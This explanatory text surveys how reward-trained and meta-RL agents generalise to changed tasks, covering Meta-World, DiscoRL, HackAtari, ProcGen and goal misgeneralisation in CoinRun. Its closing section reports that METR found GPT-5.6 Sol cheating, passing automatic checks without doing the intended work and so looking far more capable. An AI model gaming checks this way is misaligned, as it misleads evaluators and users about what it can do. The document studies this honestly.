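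Meta-RL agents generalise well to new tasks that resemble their training tasks, as the experiments with bandits and unfamiliar pictures show. They can also cope with a modest change in difficulty. Wang and colleagues' agents trained on arms that gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time did well when the odds were 60% and 40%. But agents trained only on this harder version did relatively badly on easier ones.

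The structure an agent has learned can also mislead it. In these bandits, the two arms' chances of reward always added up to 100%. Agents trained on them did worse on bandits with independent arms than agents trained on independent arms did. Suppose the left arm gives a reward 40% of the time and the right arm 10%. Most pulls of either arm fail, and an agent that has learned the old rule treats each failure as evidence that the other arm is better. It therefore keeps returning to the arm that gives a reward only 10% of the time.

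It can be hard to tell what structure an agent has learned. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* compares people with a meta-RL agent on a game where players uncover red tiles on a 7 × 7 board and avoid blue ones. Some boards followed an abstract rule, while others had similar statistics, such as which tiles tended to match their neighbours, but no rule. People did better on the boards with a rule, and neural networks typically did better on the boards without one. An agent can therefore adapt quickly to new tasks from the family it was trained on without having learned the rule a person would use to handle tasks outside that family.

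### New kinds of task

In *Meta-World* (2019), Yu, Quillen and colleagues tested meta-RL on 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pushing a block. They thought earlier tests were too narrow because many changed only a simulated robot's running speed or direction. In the easiest test, ML1, the agent practises one task with 50 arrangements of objects and goals, then faces 50 new ones. In ML10, it trains on ten tasks and then has a few attempts at each of five others. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of an agent that has learned to close a drawer and now has to open one.

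The agents learned to handle new arrangements of a single task reasonably well, but they often failed at new tasks. On ML10, RL² succeeded 86.9% of the time on its training tasks but only 35.8% on new ones, and MAML succeeded 31.6% of the time on new ones. Even the new tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks, because they used the same arm, the same controls and similar rewards.

Progress on this test has been slow. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports modest results from both RL² and MAML, with no statistically significant difference between them. It also reports a continuing gap between performance on new arrangements of familiar tasks and performance on new kinds of task. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranked seven methods by their success on ML10's five test tasks throughout training. MAML, then eight years old, had the best average rank, ahead of several transformers.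 Ten training tasks may be too few for any method to learn what robot tasks in general have in common.

### Many more tasks, and transformers

The most impressive results come from training on far more tasks. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field's development from early methods such as RL² to AdA, an agent that DeepMind presented in 2023. DeepMind trained AdA in a simulated 3D world with over $10^{40}$ possible tasks, which differed in their layout, goals and rules for what happens when objects touch. When DeepMind tested AdA on tasks kept out of training, its weights stayed fixed, but it tried things out, discovered the rules and improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

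This is much stronger evidence of adaptability than the bandit tasks provide. But the new tasks took place in the same world and combined the same kinds of objects and rules. AdA's success within this very large family of tasks doesn't mean it could learn to open a drawer with a robot arm.

AdA is also an example of in-context RL, in which a transformer improves by trial and error using a record of its earlier attempts, with no change to its weights. A transformer can learn to do this without being trained by RL. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues recorded ordinary RL agents throughout their training on many small tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each agent's next action from that agent's history. Because the agents improved during training, the transformer learned to improve its own actions over repeated attempts. On new tasks from the same families, it needed fewer attempts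 to learn than the agents it had imitated. The method worked only when the transformer's input was long enough to include several attempts.

Language models can do something similar. In 2025, Kefan Song and colleagues gave a language model its own earlier answers with a numerical score for each, and asked it to try again. Its answers improved over repeated attempts at number puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. A language model's training text covers so much that it is hard to say whether this is generalisation outside the training family.

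### A learning rule discovered by machine

In the methods above, the fast learning procedure is part of one trained network. DiscoRL, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, instead learns a rule for changing the weights of other networks. Engineers can use that rule to train a new agent from scratch on a game with a different screen and different controls.

The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent changes its weights to move its policy and predictions towards those targets, as a TD agent moves its value estimate towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. At first the meta-network and its targets are random. The researchers run many agents in many games, calculate how a small change in the meta-network would have affected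 the agents' later rewards, and adjust it to increase those rewards. Some of the agents' predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so training can find quantities other than value that are useful to predict.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on ProcGen and on DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then added those two suites to the search to produce Disco103. They also used both rules to train agents on three benchmarks that were in neither search: *Crafter*, *NetHack* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. They report that the rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, and that they improved as the search included more games and more varied ones.

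This is strong evidence that engineers can obtain a general learning rule without copying a brain circuit. Human ideas still shaped the search, since researchers chose the agents' basic design and the information the rule received. The result also doesn't suggest that the older ideas were mistaken. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper by some of the same researchers, describes an earlier search that found its own alternative to value and learned to update predictions using later predictions, as TD learning does. The designers had supplied the later predictions as an input, but the search found how to use them.

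When DiscoRL is tested on a new ProcGen game, its learning rule stays fixed, but the agent learns the game from scratch. Success shows that the rule works on new games, but it doesn't show that the trained agent would cope if the game later changed.

How well the rule works may also depend on the kind of agent it trains. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used the released Disco103 to train small networks on Atari games for 4 million steps. The networks received 128 numbers from the console's memory instead of images. The table gives final scores averaged over five agents, and higher is better.

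| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| *Acrobot* | −97 | −82 |
| *LunarLander* | 94 | 188 |
| *Breakout* | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| *Space Invaders* | 220 | 297 |
| *Qbert* | 874 | 409 |
| *Seaquest* | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than a ten-year-old algorithm on four of the six tasks, including two Atari games that had been used to discover it. This suggests that the rule is less general than its range of benchmarks implies, but it doesn't contradict the published results, which came from much larger networks and longer training. Better settings might have helped, although *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) found that tuning the learning rate and the randomness of the agents' choices made almost no difference to Disco103 on two tasks with several agents.

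Gaspard also discovered a new rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. Agents trained with it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on four new games from the same generator, but scored below DQN on all six tasks in the table. The search was far smaller than DeepMind's, which used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours to find Disco103, so more computing power might narrow the difference.

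A discovered rule is also harder to check than a designed one. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several ways to search for learning rules and concludes that neural-network rules scale best but are almost completely uninterpretable. A researcher can work out by hand why TD learning diverges in a network with one weight, but if Disco103 failed on a new task, they could not find a comparable explanation in its equations.

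## How reward-trained agents perform when the task changes

Researchers can't read Disco103's learning rule, but they can test how the agents it trains perform in conditions that weren't part of their training. They have tested many other agents this way, most of which combine several of the ideas described so far. DQN uses TD learning and experience replay, C51 adds a prediction of the whole distribution of rewards, and PPO pairs an actor with a critic. When such an agent fails, researchers can't tell from the failure alone which component was responsible. The cause may also be the network, the reward or how varied the training was, rather than an idea borrowed from animal learning or the basal ganglia.

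### Other versions of the same Atari game

Many Atari cartridges held several versions of one game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the standard version of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other versions without further training. The table gives average scores for *Freeway*, in which a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a busy road. The last column is for an agent that repeats the best single action.

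| Version | DQN trained on the standard version | DQN trained on this version | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.4 | 31.4 | 23.0 |
| Some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| More and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

A person who had learned the standard version would probably keep moving up and avoiding cars. DQN must have learned something more specific, because on the busiest road it did worse than an agent that ignored the screen. That version is hard for DQN in any case, as the middle column shows.

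Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agent at intervals during training. Its scores on the busier roads rose at first and then fell as it refined its play for the standard road. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network fits details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

The researchers tried two common remedies together. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on just a few, and L2 regularisation penalises large weights. In *Freeway*, the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8 on the busiest road and from 15.8 to 20.6 with changing speeds. But the researchers had used *Freeway* to choose the strength of both remedies. In a version of *Breakout* with hidden bricks, the score fell from 43.4 to 31.0.

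Regularisation was more useful as preparation for further training. After another 50 million frames on the busiest road, the regularised agents scored 25.4, compared with 7.5 for agents trained only on that road for 100 million frames. Farebrother and colleagues had no success in these games with MAML, the meta-learning method designed to find starting weights that adapt quickly.

### Games that become easier

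An agent may score lower on a changed game only because the change made the game harder. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) therefore included changes that should help a player. The researchers stopped cars, removed enemies and recoloured objects by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play. The suite had 50 changes to 16 games. They compared PPO, trained for 10 million frames, with at least three people per game.

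| Change | PPO: standard → changed | PPO trained on the change | People: standard → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: all cars the same colour | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| *Pong*: opponent stops after returning the ball | 16.0 → −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| *Boxing*: player can use only one arm | 90.9 → 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
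| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |

In standard *Pong*, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height. PPO learned to rely on the paddle and missed the ball when the opponent stood still, although it could learn the changed game well if trained on it.

The zero for *Kangaroo* in the table reflects a problem of reward and exploration as much as a failure to generalise. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey, but an agent can score 4.5 times as much by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys takes away its main source of points. Agents trained on the safe version also scored zero, because they never climbed far enough to discover the reward for reaching the joey. They learned to reach the joey when the researchers started them on a random floor.

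In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) expanded the suite to over 220 changes and tested six deep-RL agents trained for 200 million frames. The table shows four of these agents. IMPALA is an actor–critic system that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Change | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
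| *Pong*: opponent stops | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Boxing*: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Boxing*: players swap positions | 92 → 47 | 77 → −16 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Breakout*: all blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

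To compare games with different scoring scales, the researchers measured each agent's lead over random play. If random play scores −20 in both versions of *Pong*, PPO's lead falls from 38 points to 5, a drop of 87%. People also tried 15 of the changes, one for each game. On those changes, IMPALA lost more than half its lead in ten games, and the other deep agents generally did worse.

About 130 people each played one game. Their average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change made police cars chase the player constantly, and fell more in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze. People practiced for only 10 to 15 minutes, while each agent had played for over 900 hours.

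The gap between people and agents is harder to measure than those figures suggest. People always played the changed game last, after another 15 minutes on the standard one, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They could also keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights stayed fixed, and they already knew what objects such as cars were. These differences don't explain why an agent that wins at *Boxing* with a white player loses when the player is red.

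Comparing DQN with C51 gives a rough test of whether one borrowed component, distributional RL, protects agents when the task changes. The two have the same kind of network and came from the same collection of pretrained agents. C51 was not visibly better protected in these games, but it also started from a lower score in several of them, so the comparison isn't a proper ablation.

IMPALA handled the changes best among the deep agents. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) suggest that its varied experience, smoother updates or correction for off-policy data may explain this. Its network may also have helped, but comparing IMPALA with PPO can't show whether it did, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether PPO used a similar network.

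Changes of colour had little effect on agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels. Performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games for the best of them, which chose actions with decision trees. Most of these agents still failed when the gameplay changed.

### Seeing the game from the player's position

A list of objects normally gives each object's position on the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave positions relative to the player instead. People often describe locations relative to themselves or a landmark, and this partly inspired the design. Suppose the player is at position 40 and a cauldron is at 45. The agent receives the number 5, and it still receives 5 if the whole scene moves 10 pixels to the right. For any shift $c$,

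$$(p_{\text{object}} + c) - (p_{\text{player}} + c) = p_{\text{object}} - p_{\text{player}}$$

An agent with screen positions has to learn separately that the cauldron is worth collecting at 45 and at 55.

The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on changed versions of ten. The table shows how much of its performance each agent lost.

| Agent | Screen contents shifted | HackAtari changes |
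|---|---|---|
| PPO with pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | About 1% | 4% |

This is a good ablation because the two transformers differ only in their input. The first column mostly confirms the equation, but the second includes changes the equation doesn't cover. Relative positions also raised the transformer's score on the standard games from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level.

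The improvement depends on choosing the right reference point. In a separate game of tag, the transformer made 1.8 catches per episode with screen positions and 22.4 with positions relative to the player. It made only 1.4 with positions relative to a fixed landmark and 0.7 with positions relative to an irrelevant moving object. A designer has to know which object matters, much as the designers of the modular navigation agents had to know which quantities to separate. The Atari agents also read exact positions from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera couldn't do.

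PPO's loss of only 7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier HackAtari results, because the games, the changes and the calculation were all different. Derstroff and colleagues measured performance relative to the lowest possible score instead of the score from random play, and they averaged only the middle half of the results. Such choices can evidently make the same kind of agent look robust or fragile.

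Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *JAXtari* that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score doesn't always mean poor generalisation. They rebuilt Atari games so that researchers can edit them directly, and tested PPO on changed versions of 15 games. Most changes lowered its performance, including simplifications. These results agree with the earlier ones, but all four studies that used HackAtari or its successors come from overlapping teams centred on one German university. The 2018 study of DQN, which found the same weakness, is more independent.

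### New levels in ProcGen

Altered Atari games test an agent that trained on a single version of the game. In ProcGen, the agent trains on many levels, which should make it harder to succeed by memorising. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the standard procedure, in which an agent trains on the first 200 levels of a game and is then tested on levels drawn from an unlimited supply. The generalisation gap is the agent's average score on the training levels minus its average on the new ones, so averages of 9 and 6 would give a gap of 3.

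Training on more levels narrows the gap between an agent's scores on the training levels and its scores on new ones. When Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced ProcGen, they found that agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels, and that closing the gap could take as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels. A larger set makes memorising less useful, so agents can earn reward more easily by learning skills that work on every level.

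Regularisation also helps. In an earlier study of *CoinRun*, one of the games that later joined ProcGen, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents did better on new levels when trained with dropout, L2 regularisation or altered copies of the screen images. Deeper networks also generalised better. These methods came from image recognition and draw little on research into the basal ganglia.

Some changes to the learning method, such as using separate networks for the actor and critic, have also helped. Lyle and colleagues found that TD learning weakens generalisation between states. It may therefore contribute to the gap, but we can't tell how much from an agent's ProcGen score alone.

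*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) argues that agents generalise better when they see sharper images. It compares the standard network, Impala, with Impoola, which averages each detected feature over the whole image before choosing an action. It tests both on unseen levels of all 16 games, with images from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels. The averaging makes a feature's exact position matter less and keeps the number of weights from growing with image size.

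The gap needs careful interpretation, as the title of *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) suggests. Suppose random play earns 5 points in the example above. The agent's lead over random play then falls from 4 points to 1, a loss of 75%, although its raw score falls by only a third. An agent that plays at random everywhere has no gap. The way an agent chooses actions can also affect the gap. An agent that always takes its most probable action may walk into a wall forever on an unfamiliar level, when sometimes taking a less probable action might free it.

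### Running past the coin

In *CoinRun*, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained in a maze game with the cheese always in the top right corner also kept going to that corner after the cheese moved.

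This is a real version of the agent that followed the lamp. Its skills generalised to new levels, but its goal didn't generalise as the designers wanted. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, so the reward matched the goal, but two different policies earned the same amount in training. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points, and one agent seeks the coin while another runs to the right. On 100 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, both average 10, so the reward doesn't favour either agent, and thousands more such levels wouldn't change that. If the coin is somewhere else on 2 of the 100 levels and the second agent misses it both times, that agent averages 9.8, and the reward now favours the first. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a few per cent of training levels made agents less likely to ignore it.

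A critic can predict the reward equally well from the distance to the coin or the distance to the end wall, so its TD errors support either goal. Any method that learned only from those rewards on those levels would face the same ambiguity, so the experiment doesn't show that the actor–critic design or TD learning is the cause. The goal the agent acquires depends on what its network learns more easily, and running right is simple.

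The normal ProcGen test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the coin is also at the end of the unseen levels. An agent could do as well on those levels as on its training levels and still be pursuing the wrong goal.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues put the *Pong* agent that watches its opponent's paddle in the same category as the *CoinRun* agent. The failures look different, though, because the *Pong* agent can no longer return the ball when the cue disappears, so the mistake shows up quickly in its score, while the *CoinRun* agent keeps all of its ability. *Kangaroo* is different again, because the game's points favour punching monkeys, and an agent that does so has learned exactly what it was rewarded for.

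### Tests designed for animals

Comparative psychologists have long studied how animals deal with unfamiliar problems, for instance by checking whether an animal will walk around a transparent barrier to reach food. The Animal-AI Environment, which Benjamin Beyret and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns experiments like these into tasks in a simulated 3D arena, where an agent earns reward by collecting food. In a competition that year, entrants could train their agents with the kinds of objects used in the tests, such as walls, ramps and tunnels, but didn't know the tests in advance.

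*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents, including the competition's two best, on some of the tests. Children and agents did about equally well at basic navigation. The children did significantly better when they had to take a detour, remember food that had gone out of sight, or work out where food was by ruling out other places. Both groups did poorly on tasks that required using an object as a tool.

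This pattern is more informative than a single score because it shows a specific weakness. An agent that can steer to visible food but not to hidden food may have poor memory, or it may never have had a reason to learn about hidden food in training. The entrants differed in their networks, training arenas and rewards, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

Children and agents could do the same tasks in the same simulated arena. Comparisons with animals are less exact, because a bird in a laboratory has its own body, real hunger and a lifetime of experience with solid objects. Its success rate on a barrier task doesn't measure quite the same thing as an agent's on the simulated version.

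Language models can also take the tests. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024), Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues let several models that accept images control the agent. The models completed some tasks without special training, but children did better. Those models are now two years old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. It is also weak evidence about reward-based learning, because the models learned mostly from text and only partly from reward.

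### Cheating and unfamiliar games in 2026

The same question about goals arises with today's most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

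The range is so wide because an attempt can pass the automatic check without doing the work the task's designers intended. Counting such attempts as successes makes the model look more than 20 times as capable as it does under the strictest scoring. METR had also warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the upper figure is only a rough estimate. The lower figure is better evidence of what the model can do without cheating, but anyone relying on the model also needs to know how often it cheats.

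AI performance in unfamiliar games has improved quickly. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a collection of interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI score at release was 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

That is a large change from the Atari agents that failed when a car stopped or a paddle changed colour. But the systems are hardly comparable, because the Atari agents learned one game with no prior training, while Astra started with extensive general training, and companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's architecture, so nobody outside the company can say whether any component resembling the basal ganglia contributed.

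On the same day, ARC Prize also tested Astra with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model during a long game. Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points higher than in the other test. The model was the same in both tests, so the increase came from the software.
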